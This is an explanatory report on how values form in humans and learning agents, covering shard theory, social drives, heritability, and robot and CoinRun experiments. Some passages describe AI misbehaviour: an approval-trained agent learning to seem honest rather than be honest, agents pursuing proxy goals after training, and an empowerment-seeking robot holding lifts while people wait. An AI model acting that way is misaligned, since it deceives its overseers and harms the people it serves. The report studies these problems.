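Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner published shard theory in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner worked, describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that form when something rewarding happens and become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out close to random, and that the brain learns both from reward and by predicting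 what it will sense next. Crude inborn circuits deliver the reward for things like the taste of sugar.

Their main example is a baby who comes to value juice:

1. The baby happens to sip from a juice pouch. Sugar reaches its tongue, and an inborn circuit delivers reward.
2. Credit assignment, the process that strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to a reward, makes the baby more likely to reach when a pouch is in front of it.
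3. Sometimes the pouch is across the room. Moving towards it also leads to juice, so that tendency grows too.
4. The baby's world model improves until it can represent a pouch that is out of sight. Thinking about where the pouch might be now leads to juice, and reward strengthens the thinking.
5. Once the child can plan, thoughts of juice push it towards plans that end with a pouch in its hand.

The same process can produce less greedy values. In CHAI's example, a person's reward circuitry responds when a friend smiles, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke.

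Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans. A crude way to write this down (mine, not theirs) is to let $a_i(c)$ be how active shard $i$ is in context $c$, and $b_i(p)$ how strongly it favours plan $p$. The person then picks the plan with the highest score:

$$S(p,c)=\sum_i a_i(c)\,b_i(p)$$

Suppose a colleague's juice is in the office fridge. A person's juice shard favours taking it with strength 3, their friendship shard opposes taking it with strength 5, and leaving it scores 0. When the colleague is in the room, both shards are fully active, so taking the juice scores −2 and the person leaves it. When the colleague is on holiday, the friendship shard is only 0.4 active, so taking the juice scores $3-0.4\times5=1$ and the person takes it. The person's behaviour has changed, but the strengths of the two shards have not, so the theft isn't evidence of a change in values. On this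 picture, values can also change piecemeal, because a reward strengthens whatever was active at the time and may not affect how the person acts in other situations.

The bidding has some biological precedent. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes how a lamprey, a primitive fish, decides what to do. Separate regions of its pallium, the structure that became the cortex in mammals, specialise in tracking prey, fleeing or clinging to a rock. Each sends a bid to the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest bid control the muscles. This is decent evidence that brains choose by competition, but it does little to explain how a person comes to care about fair taxes.

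### What a genome can specify

Turner's argument that the inborn part is so crude starts from the difficulty engineers have in finding where a trained neural network represents trees, since the location depends on the details of training. The problem is worse for a genome, which has to lay down its circuits before the learning happens. The neurons that will represent death probably differ from person to person, so no gene can wire fear directly to them. Evolution therefore had to attach reward and punishment to things that a simple circuit can detect, like sweetness and pain.

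People often support this with an argument from capacity. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying at most 2 bits, or about 750 megabytes in all. That is far too little to set each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses individually, but plenty for a list of a few hundred preferences. So the capacity argument shows that experience must set most of the wiring, but only the argument about location bears on whether experience also sets most of the values.

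Genomes can build spines and retinas without access to finished ones, because selection keeps the variants that work. Evolutionary psychologists offer this as an answer to the location argument, but a retina forms in the same place in everybody, and the concept of death presumably doesn't. A better answer is that a genome can reach a learned concept indirectly, by supplying a detector that fires when the concept applies. Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, thinks that people have inborn detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. As a baby learned what a person is, these detectors would fire roughly when a person was present, and rewards tied to them would become attached to the new concept. If that is right, the genome can influence values much more finely than a reward for sugar would suggest, though still without specifying the finished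 value.

### Two learning processes and a set of social drives

Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that the cortex starts out knowing very little, but is more definite than they are about what steers it. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the brain as having large learning systems, chiefly the cortex, and an evolved steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem. As in his hypothetical AI, separate processes train the world model and the desires, and in people the steering system supplies the reward. Byrnes claims that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from that reward.

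Byrnes gives several reasons. MuZero, a game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and it would never start pursuing justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes also accepts Hume's claim that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be, and a cortex that only predicts has only facts to work from.

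The rodent evidence seems to me the strongest of these. MuZero has no source of behaviour other than reward, so it doesn't show what a brain might learn by copying. A language model trained only to predict text can produce a decent speech in favour of justice without ever receiving a reward. Byrnes responds that such a model turns observations straight into behaviour, which he considers profoundly different from human social imitation and from anything else in biology. He also reports that neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly accept the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it.

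Byrnes's more recent *Notes* propose two social drives to explain how a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus could make somebody honest. "Sympathy Reward" is the pleasure of thinking that a friend feels good, and the displeasure of thinking that a friend feels bad. "Approval Reward" is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you. With enemies, the pleasure and displeasure are reversed, so people enjoy their enemies' suffering and like picking fights.

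Approval can then motivate a person even when nobody else is present. A person first finds it rewarding to see a friend's approval, later enjoys imagining it, and eventually takes pride in being someone who would deserve it. Byrnes describes two routes to such pride through the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may admire people who love wine and take it up because they would approve. Or he may simply love wine, come to admire others who love it too, and feel proud of resembling them. The first kind of pride would presumably be more fragile, because Bob could move to another city and make new friends who drink beer, but he would still like the taste of wine. Byrnes doesn't test this, and he says that his ideas here badly need scrutiny.

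His account allows for quite sudden change. Some people regard bees as automatons until they read a blog post or their friends start to care about bees, and then they care too. The drive behind their sympathy may be the same as before, but it now applies to bees.

### Values from language and other people

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, accepts many of these mechanisms but gives them a smaller role. He thinks human values are mostly concepts people pick up from their culture, above all through language, and that inborn drives constrain them only loosely. Hunger and cold dominate when they are pressing, but in a rich country they seldom are. This leaves people a lot of freedom in how to act, and they decide by asking what someone like them should do.

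In his account, the cortex learns concepts such as fairness or loyalty because they help it predict what people say and do. Parents and neighbours talk about right and wrong constantly, so these concepts become prominent. Praise and blame then link these concepts to reward, and the brain learns a model that assigns reward to concepts. This model generalises, so anything the brain represents as similar to a good thing will also seem good.

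That last step lets values change without any reward. Suppose that the brain represents a concept as a list of numbers $x$ and scores it as $w\cdot x$, and that it has learned the weights $w=(1,0)$ from reward. Fairness is represented as $(0.9,0.2)$ and scores 0.9. A new tax policy is represented as $(0.1,0.9)$ and scores 0.1. If the news keeps mentioning the policy and fairness together, predictive learning may move the policy to $(0.6,0.7)$, where it scores 0.6. The person now likes the policy, although $w$ hasn't changed and the policy has brought no reward. Millidge thinks that propaganda works this way, and that the same process explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated issues are correlated. In temporal-difference learning, by contrast, the estimates for the robot's corridor and dock changed only when the robot went to them.

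Byrnes had two main objections to this. He argued that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating when hungry, so a comfortable person doesn't lack inborn rewards. He also saw nothing special about words, since a person may value only one of a word's two meanings, and some people struggle to put their values into words. Millidge made concessions on both points. He agreed that status is directly rewarding, and explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which language tends to shape.

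After these concessions, the two accounts are fairly compatible. A drive for approval gives people a reason to care what their community values, and the community determines what those values are, which might be piety in one town and surfing in another. But to explain a particular value, Millidge would study the learned concepts and the rewards that the cortex assigns to them, while Byrnes would study the hypothalamus. Millidge calls his proposal highly speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong, and there isn't yet enough evidence from neuroscience to decide between the two accounts.

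### The objection from heritability

Twin studies suggest that differences in upbringing do not explain most of the differences between people's values. We would expect them to if everybody started with the same few crude drives and experience did the rest.

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences. The usual estimate compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Let $h^2$ be the heritability and $c^2$ the share of variation due to the home that twins grow up in together. The correlations between twins are then

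$$r_{\text{identical}}=h^2+c^2,\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}}=\tfrac12h^2+c^2,$$

and subtracting gives $h^2=2\,(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}})$. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.4, the heritability is 0.4 and the shared home accounts for 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from measurement error and from whatever happens to one twin but not the other.

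Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled 2,748 twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Vukasović and Bratko (2015) combined 134 studies of personality and found a heritability of about 0.40. The figure for political values is also about 0.40. Hatemi and colleagues (2014) analysed more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and found genetic influence on every measure of ideology except a question that used the phrase "Left-Right". Growing up in the same home often has surprisingly little effect.

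The way heritability changes with age is further evidence against a simple version of shard theory. If genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall as children grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises, from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. One study of children between the ages of two and seven found that the heritability of kind and helpful behaviour also rose.

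Turner replied that a trait's heritability doesn't show how genes produce it. Mathematical ability is heritable too, yet our ancestors never faced selection for algebra, so there is presumably no inborn algebra circuit. Genes could instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn or how their neurons initially connect, and they could influence values in similarly indirect ways. If one person's brain gives a little more reward for approval and another's reacts a little more strongly to disgust, the two may well end up voting differently, even if neither has a gene for supporting a particular party. Byrnes adds that the inborn reward function changes as the body matures. Sex drive rises at puberty, for example, so genes can have effects at fifteen that weren't visible at five. Children also choose more of their own surroundings as they get older, and a sociable child will seek out experiences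 that make them more sociable.

The heritability figures may be too high. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev points out that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared home as heritability. Suppose a fraction $k$ of the variation comes from genes that matter only in certain homes. Identical twins share both the genes and the home, so this adds $k$ to their correlation. Fraternal twins share the home and half the genes, so it adds $k/2$ to theirs. The formula then adds $2(k-k/2)=k$ to the heritability, even though this variation also depends on the home.

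I think the objection works against the view that all people have the same drives, but not against the view that people learn their values from drives that differ. It also has less to do with value change than one might expect, because even a highly heritable trait can change enormously within a person's life, as height does during childhood.

### Does reasoning make values less local?

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* draws on the psychology of learning. Shard theory resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat what brought it reward in a particular setting. But conditioning is only one of the ways people learn. They also reason about what they are doing, and reasoning can link situations that have no reward in common. A person who decides to eat less sugar will apply the decision to juice, birthday cake and foods they have never tasted. People base much of such decisions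 on what others have told them.

If so, a single argument could change someone's behaviour in dozens of contexts at once, and the piecemeal change that shard theory suggests would be only one of the ways values change. Values could then change faster than they would through reward alone, and a tester who sampled a few familiar situations might miss the change or overestimate it.

Pope and Turner do have an answer, because their theory includes a planner and allows for abstract shards. A shard for being healthy might steer a person away from the sweet shop so that the candy shard never becomes active. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope described values as partly a bias in which plans come to mind and partly a set of preferences for comparing those plans. When people are asked what will happen to beetles if an experimenter punishes groups that breed too fast, they first think of beetles that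 nobly restrain themselves. This prediction is wrong, but it shows that human values affect which ideas come to mind before people evaluate them. Pope also thinks that other people's reactions help determine which of our tendencies we endorse and want to keep. Most people want to stay good, for example, but few care whether they stay better at one programming language than another.

Reasoning clearly doesn't fully control what people do, since many who decide to diet fail to stick to it. In *The Role of Dopamine in Value-Based Attentional Orienting* (2016), Anderson and colleagues had people search for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. The colours that had earned money kept catching people's attention afterwards, most of all in those who released more dopamine. So past rewards can keep drawing a person's attention even after they have decided to look for something else. After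 writing *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, its author agreed that the theory describes very basic learning systems correctly, and wondered whether larger ones that run for longer might develop higher-level goals. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much reward learning and reasoning each contribute to human values, which nobody has measured.

### How much do adults' values change?

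People learn all their lives, so if continued learning tended to produce large changes in values, surveys that follow the same adults over time should show those changes.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from a large American survey that interviewed each person three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Many people gave different answers at different interviews, but that alone doesn't show lasting change. Suppose someone's answers on a five-point scale go from 2 to 4. If they have really changed their mind, their third answer should be closer to 4 than to 2. If they have a settled view around 3 and their answers fluctuate, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does. The results were complicated, but they fitted settled views better than lasting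 change. Most of the movement looked like short-lived fluctuation or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

Sears and Funk (1999) used surveys from 1940 to 1977 of people whom the psychologist Lewis Terman had selected as gifted children in California. The participants' party loyalty and political ideology were highly stable from early adulthood to around retirement, even though they lived through a world war, the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. But they were unusually clever and mostly prosperous, so they may not be typical.

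This is good evidence that lifelong learning need not bring large changes in values. Adults' world models shift a great deal while their political values shift little, so at least some of the derivatives in the formula at the start are small. It is weaker evidence that nothing could shift those values, because most adults live among people who agree with them and choose news that suits them, and a survey can't show how the same person would have answered after twenty years somewhere else. Political attitudes are also only some of what people value. If someone gradually came to treat their neighbours differently but went on describing themselves in the same words, surveys of this sort would miss the change.

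### What carries over to machines

Pope wants machines to acquire values through a process as close as possible to the one that gave us ours, because we don't fully know what our values are. On the AXRP podcast, he compared this to reproducing a painting without knowing which of its features matter. He said it would be better to have a person paint a copy than to print a photograph, which would match every pixel but miss the brushwork and the smell. He also thought the two processes were already quite similar, since brains and language models both learn mainly by prediction and then use a smaller amount of reward to direct what they have learned.

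Byrnes is much more cautious about the comparison. He attributes the abilities of language models overwhelmingly to imitation, so he doesn't expect us to learn much from their good behaviour or their faults about a machine that learns as a brain does. He does want to give such a machine some human drives. Programmers could include sympathy and a desire for approval but leave out pleasure in an enemy's pain. They could also choose whose approval the machine cares about, whereas parents can't make that choice for their teenagers. But an agent that learns from approval may find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, because the listener's immediate reaction depends on how the agent comes across.

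Humans and machines probably share the general mechanism. Any agent that learns from reward and has a good world model could come to value things its drives aren't directly about, as the robot already values its dock. The content of human values depends much more on biology. A robot with only a drive for charge doesn't find a smile rewarding, has no inborn face detector, and won't go through puberty. It also may not live among equals. Byrnes worries that some human honesty depends on the chance of being caught, which would disappear for a machine far more capable than the people around it. But he also reports that he minds lying even when the listener wouldn't care. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive great power, but only under the right conditions, though his evidence is mostly introspection.

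I would be most reluctant to assume that an artificial agent's values will become as stable as an adult's. The adults in those surveys had decades of learning behind them, brains that no longer changed as readily as a child's, and friends who would have noticed if they had become very different people. An artificial agent learns at whatever rate its engineers choose, and its learning may never slow as a person's does by middle age. To make its values settle in the same way, the engineers would first need to know whether slower learning, steady surroundings or genes contributed most to stability in people, and they can't learn that from the surveys.

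## How do world models and affordances decide what an agent comes to value?

Two robots with the same drive and the same learning rule can end up valuing different things. Temporal-difference learning adjusts one estimate for each situation the agent can tell apart, so the agent's world model limits what it can come to favour. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 12 for each visit to the loading-bay dock and 4 for each visit to the third-floor dock, where it usually has to leave early. If its map records only whether it is at a dock, the robot has a single estimate for both. With equal numbers of visits, that estimate approaches 8, and the robot comes to like docks in general. If the map also records the floor, the robot learns separate estimates of 12 and 4 and can prefer the loading bay.

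What the agent can do also affects what it comes to value, because it learns mostly from the results of its own actions. A robot without an arm could pass the same cupboard for years and never discover the spare batteries inside.

### Affordances as relations

An affordance is a relation between an agent and its surroundings, such as a robot being able to charge at a socket that fits its plug. Minai quotes Gibson's phrase for this, "the complementarity of the animal and the environment", and adds that a useful world model has to be about as detailed as the agent's affordances require. A wheeled robot's model needs to include where the stairs are, but a legged robot's model also needs to include how high each step is.

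*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) expresses the relation as an affordance function $F(\alpha\mid x,a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in situation $x$ causes a change $\alpha$ in some other part of the world or of the agent. In the paper's example, a honey badger raises its hydration by drinking at a lake. For the robot, $x$ could be standing at a socket, $a$ pushing the plug forward, and $\alpha$ a rise in charge. In the same building, $F$ is close to 1 if the robot has the right plug and 0 if it has the wrong one.

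The robot earns reward only when its charge changes, so its learned values can start only at a pair $(x,a)$ that can change the charge, and $F$ also shows which pairs can do so.

### Two robots with one drive

A second delivery robot has the same drive for charge and the same learning rule. It can use the docks, but it also has a loudspeaker and a hatch, so it can ask people to put in a fresh battery, though they sometimes refuse. A fresh battery brings its charge to the set point of 10 units. When its charge is 6, this gives a reward of 16, compared with 12 for a dock visit.

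Suppose both robots are at charge 6, five moves from the dock, with a person one move away. With $\gamma=0.9$, the dock is worth $0.9^5\times12\approx7.1$. If people agree with probability $p$, asking is worth $0.9\times16p=14.4p$, even if a refusal leaves the robot with nothing, so asking is better when people agree more than about half the time. The first robot doesn't have the option to ask, so a nearby person changes its estimate only by blocking the corridor.

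The second robot's values then depend on how well it can tell people apart. Suppose the receptionist agrees nine times in ten and everyone else three times in ten, and the robot meets the receptionist as often as it meets all the others together. If it has only a general concept of a person, its estimate of the value of having someone in front of it approaches 9.6. If it recognises faces, its estimates approach 14.4 for the receptionist and 4.8 for the others, and it starts to linger at reception. Value will also spread back to whatever predicts a yes. That might be a friendly greeting or a parcel delivered on time, but it might also be a new employee too shy to refuse.

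After a year, one robot favours a dock and the other favours the receptionist's company. Minai expects a more serious difference of this kind between people and future machines. He argues that the machines' affordances and internal states will be so unlike ours that we won't share the concepts needed to agree on values. On a smaller scale, the first robot may have no concept of a receptionist. The gap need not be permanent, because an engineer could fit the first robot with a loudspeaker and a hatch, much as a developer can give a language model a new software tool.

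Designers face the same dependence when they choose an agent's values by hand. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that lives alone in a simulated home and decides for itself what to do. They started from the ten kinds of human motivation in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They dropped power, tradition and universalism because an agent living alone has no way to act on them in its daily life. They merged benevolence (caring for others) with conformity (following rules) because, with no one else in the home, both mean looking after the place.

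The designers chose the values here and fixed their weights, so none emerged through learning. A learning agent in that home would face a harder version of the designers' problem, because kindness and obedience would both lead it to tidy the kitchen. Its experience could not show which value it had learned, and an observer might find out only when somebody else moved in.

### When several values fit the same training

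Goal misgeneralisation, the trouble with the robot and the green exit sign, arises in this way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it with small game-playing networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, against a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

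*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent included to show how often a player collects the coin in passing. The difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it doesn't show that the agent cared about the coin at all.

In every training level, the agent reached the coin and the right-hand end at the same moment, so the reward was the same for both goals. If the programmers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead of for touching the coin, every update would have been identical, and so would the finished agent. Something other than the reward has to determine which goal the agent ends up with. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn the easier goal, which may be easier because it depends on simpler features or because the agent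 gets feedback on it more often.

A maze experiment tested this kind of preference. A network that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned about the colour more than the shape, although nothing in its training had favoured either.

More varied training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent got much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level and found that the agent could then handle coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In another maze, a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese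 had appeared over a fairly large area.

In a further experiment, the agent came to value a means to its reward. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. The robot's attachment to its dock develops in the same way, and it could also persist after the shortage that made it sensible has ended.

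These agents had stopped learning before the tests, so, as with the exit sign, their values did not change. The programmers had rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the coin, but it is hard to say exactly what it valued. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that learned the value function. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, and its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then replaced the end wall with one the character could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there.

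One might object that an agent which misses the coin is just playing badly. Langosco and colleagues answer this by asking whether its path $\tau$ looks more like the pursuit of some goal or more like a fixed set of reactions. They average the probability of the path over possible reward functions $R$, and separately over possible goalless policies $d$, which they call devices:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

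Here $\eta$ is the probability assigned to each candidate beforehand. If the agent earns little but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger, it is competently pursuing something else. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a single route and otherwise wandered. The sums cannot be computed in large environments, so for CoinRun the evidence comes from watching the agent play.

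Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to avoid the ambiguity by stating the agent's aims explicitly. Zhang and colleagues give their agent a list of numbers that says how much each of seven values matters to it. Ringstrom and Schrater get rid of the reward function altogether, partly because a single number does not show which event produced it. They use one function, $f_g(x,a)$, for the probability that an action completes the goal, and another, $f_c(x,a)$, for the probability that it breaks no constraint. The agent then maximises its chance $\kappa$ of reaching the goal safely:

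$$\kappa(x)=\max_a\Big[f_g f_c+(1-f_g)f_c\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,\kappa(x')\Big]$$

For example, if the robot's route through the lobby takes two steps, each safe with probability 0.9, its chance of arriving is 0.81. If a back corridor takes four steps, each safe with probability 0.98, its chance is about 0.92, so the robot takes the corridor. Among equally safe plans, it prefers the fastest. Such an agent would not hoard keys, because once it had one for every chest, collecting another would only slow it down.

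But both projects start from a world that someone has already divided into named states. The CoinRun network had to learn from pixels which things it could value, and neither design ensures that a learner would form the concept of a coin instead of the concept of a right-hand edge.

### Do values exist only in the interaction?

Researchers in the enactive tradition of cognitive science object to treating a value as something the agent carries around, as this report has done so far, even if the agent's surroundings helped to form it. In *Horizons for the enactive mind* (2010), quoted in *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), Di Paolo, De Jaegher and Rohde say that a situation has value to the extent that it affects whether a fragile, self-sustaining system can keep itself going. They use the term *sense-making* for the way such a system evaluates what its dealings with the world mean for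 its survival. For instance, sugar is good for a bacterium only because the bacterium has a metabolism that can use it and would die without food.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, use this idea to criticise the standard picture of an agent that is rewarded for pursuing a goal it already has. Giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem somebody has already defined, and they think much of intelligence lies in forming the problem. They also point to agents that meet without knowing each other's goals, and whose goals take shape only as they interact.

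The most direct application to machine values comes from Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020), in *Dynamic Models Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence*. They suspect that attempts to give machines human values keep failing because engineers treat values as representations inside the machine. They recommend an approach from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, which treats brain, body and environment as systems that continually change one another. If $a$ is the state of the agent (brain and body together) and $e$ the state of its environment, then

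$$\frac{da}{dt}=f(a,e),\qquad \frac{de}{dt}=g(e,a).$$

Nobody can predict what the agent will do from $f$ alone. Corrêa and de Oliveira conclude that behaviour is a property of the whole system, not of any one part. For example, *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) describes a simulation of two agents, each built around a system with a single continuous variable. On its own, such a system can only settle down or drift off in one direction, but when the agents interacted, their behaviour became chaotic. According to the study, not every such pair would behave this way, and the result may have little bearing on people.

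The two accounts make different predictions about an agent removed from its surroundings, and engineers could test them cheaply. Suppose two robots meet every day in a narrow corridor and always pass on the left. On a reward-based account, each has learned a higher value estimate for going left, so a saved copy of either one should still keep left when it meets a dummy. On the interactive account, neither copy would necessarily favor the left, because the habit may exist only while the two robots are adjusting to each other.

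The survival part of the theory is much harder to test. Suppose the engineers secretly connect a robot to the mains, so that it can never run flat, but leave its battery reading and reward unchanged. A reward-based account predicts that the robot will come to favour the loading bay as before. On the enactive account, the dock has no value for this robot because nothing is at stake for it. If the robot queues for the dock anyway, a defender can say that it has acquired a habit rather than a value, but then no behaviour could count against the theory. Corrêa and de Oliveira accept something close to this, describing the dynamical approach and its rivals as frameworks that nobody can prove or refute. They report no experiment of their own, and they expect a complete theory to keep some role for internal representations.

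CoinRun offers some support for both views. The agent ran to the right through thousands of levels it had never seen, which is easiest to explain by a disposition it carried with it. But its actor and critic favoured different things, so no single stored quantity could be called its value. For now, the interactive view is more useful as advice to test agents among the people and machines they will actually meet than as a replacement for the reward-based account.

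### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is an attempt to get values out of affordances with a formula and without a reward from outside. It measures how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. For an agent in situation $s$ that is about to take $n$ actions, it is

$$E_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s),$$

where $S_n$ is what the agent perceives at the end and $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that this perception reveals about which actions the agent chose. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing them. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Chance lowers it, because the agent then has less control over the result.

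Suppose the robot perceives only its position, and can either stay put or move one step.

| The robot's situation | Positions it can reach in one step | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Junction of four corridors | 5 | 2.32 |
| Middle of a corridor | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 |
| Anywhere, with a flat battery | 1 | 0 |

A robot that seeks empowerment will avoid a flat battery even though nobody has told it to care about charge. If each step along a straight corridor uses one unit of charge, and the robot looks at least ten steps ahead, a charge of 3 lets it reach 7 positions, which gives it 2.8 bits of empowerment. A charge of 6 gives 3.7 bits and a charge of 10 gives 4.4. The first few units therefore matter most, as they do under the original drive. But this robot has no set point, so it would keep charging past 80 per cent. It would also have a reason to value people who open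 doors for it, because they increase the number of places it can reach.

Ringstrom and Schrater propose empowerment as a way for their reward-free agent to justify its goals. In the honey badger example, a key unlocks a door to a mountain pass. Because the key gives access to new places, fetching it can make sense before the animal has a specific goal there.

Empowerment depends heavily on what the agent perceives. If the robot has ten status lights that it can set in any pattern with a single action, and a camera that can see them, it can produce 1,024 different views without moving. That gives it 10 bits of empowerment, far more than it would get from standing at any junction. The engineers could exclude the lights from what counts as perception, but then they would be deciding what the robot should care about, as they did when they wrote its reward. Empowerment also counts only the agent's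 own options. A robot that could hold every lift at its own floor would have a higher score, even if many people were waiting downstairs.

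## What happens to learned values when the environment changes?

In almost every calculation so far, the docks have worked. Now suppose the building changes but the robot's drive, reward formula and learning rule stay the same. The robot may still come to favour different things.

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies non-stationary environments by scope (which parts of the problem change) and driver (what makes them change). For agents already at work, *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists four sources of change. The first is the agent's own behaviour. If the robot waits at the loading bay every afternoon, staff may start leaving parcels there, which makes the dock more useful. The second is change that happens whatever the agent does, such as a charging cable wearing out. The third is meeting things that the agent's training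 never included, such as a fire drill that fills the corridor with people. The fourth is a change of goal. If the engineers lowered the set point to 60 per cent, they would change the drive rather than the world.

### The dock that stops charging

The robot has learned a value of 12 for the sight of the loading-bay dock and 10.8 for the corridor. One night the dock's power supply fails, and plugging in starts to earn a reward of 0. The step size is still 0.1, so after $n$ failed visits the estimate for the dock is $12\times0.9^n$. It falls below half its old value after 7 visits and below a tenth after 22.

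The corridor's estimate falls more slowly because the robot corrects it towards the dock's estimate rather than the reward itself. After $n$ failures, the corridor's estimate is $0.9^n(10.8+1.2n)$.

| Failed visits | Sight of the dock | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 10.80 |
| 1 | 10.80 | 10.80 |
| 7 | 5.74 | 9.18 |
| 17 | 2.00 | 5.20 |
| 22 | 1.18 | 3.66 |

From the second failure on, the robot assigns a higher value to the corridor than to the dock it leads to. It may keep turning into the corridor long after it has mostly stopped valuing plugging in. The rats that Balleine and colleagues made ill also cut back first on the action nearest the sugar.

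A larger step size $\alpha$ would speed this up, but it would also make the robot's preferences less steady while the dock works. Suppose queues make the reward for a visit vary around 12 with a standard deviation of 4. In the long run, the estimate varies with a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Failures until below half | Failures until below a tenth | Variation while the dock works |
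|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 0.3 |

A robot with a step size of 0.5 learns almost immediately that a dock has stopped working, but it may also abandon a good dock after two unlucky mornings. So some changes in a fast learner's preferences come from chance and would happen even if nothing in the building ever changed.

When a reward changes gradually, the robot's estimate lags behind it by a steady amount. Suppose the cable wears, so that each visit earns $d$ less than the one before. Once the estimate is falling as fast as the reward, every update must lower it by $d$, so the error must be $d/\alpha$. With $d=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the robot always expects 1 more than the dock delivers. If another dock reliably earns 8, the robot switches when its estimate for the worn dock reaches 8. By then the worn dock is delivering only 7, so the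 robot switches ten visits late. The delay is $1/\alpha$ visits however fast the cable wears.

The robot can keep its estimate for a dock current only by visiting that dock. Suppose it always goes to the dock with the higher estimate, and its alternative to the loading bay is the third-floor dock, which earns 4. After 10 failures, the loading bay's estimate is 4.18, so the robot tries it once more. After 11 failures, the estimate is 3.77 and the robot moves to the third floor. If an electrician repairs the loading-bay dock that night, the robot never goes back, so the estimate stays at 3.77.

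Now take an identical copy in an identical building where the electrician came one visit earlier. This copy still rates the loading bay at 4.18, so it goes back, earns 12, and its estimate climbs towards 12 again. The two robots have the same drive and code, and their buildings are now the same too, but one favours the loading bay and the other favours the third floor because it had one more failed visit. A robot tends to correct an estimate that is too high, because it acts on that estimate and earns less than expected, but nothing similar corrects an estimate that is too low.

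Random exploration would help. If the robot picked one of the five docks at random on one trip in ten, it would try the loading bay about once in 50 trips. One good visit would raise the estimate from 3.77 to 4.59, and the robot would prefer that dock again. Exploration is a less attractive solution when the agent is avoiding something that was dangerous. For example, few building managers would want the robot to keep checking whether the stairs are still wet.

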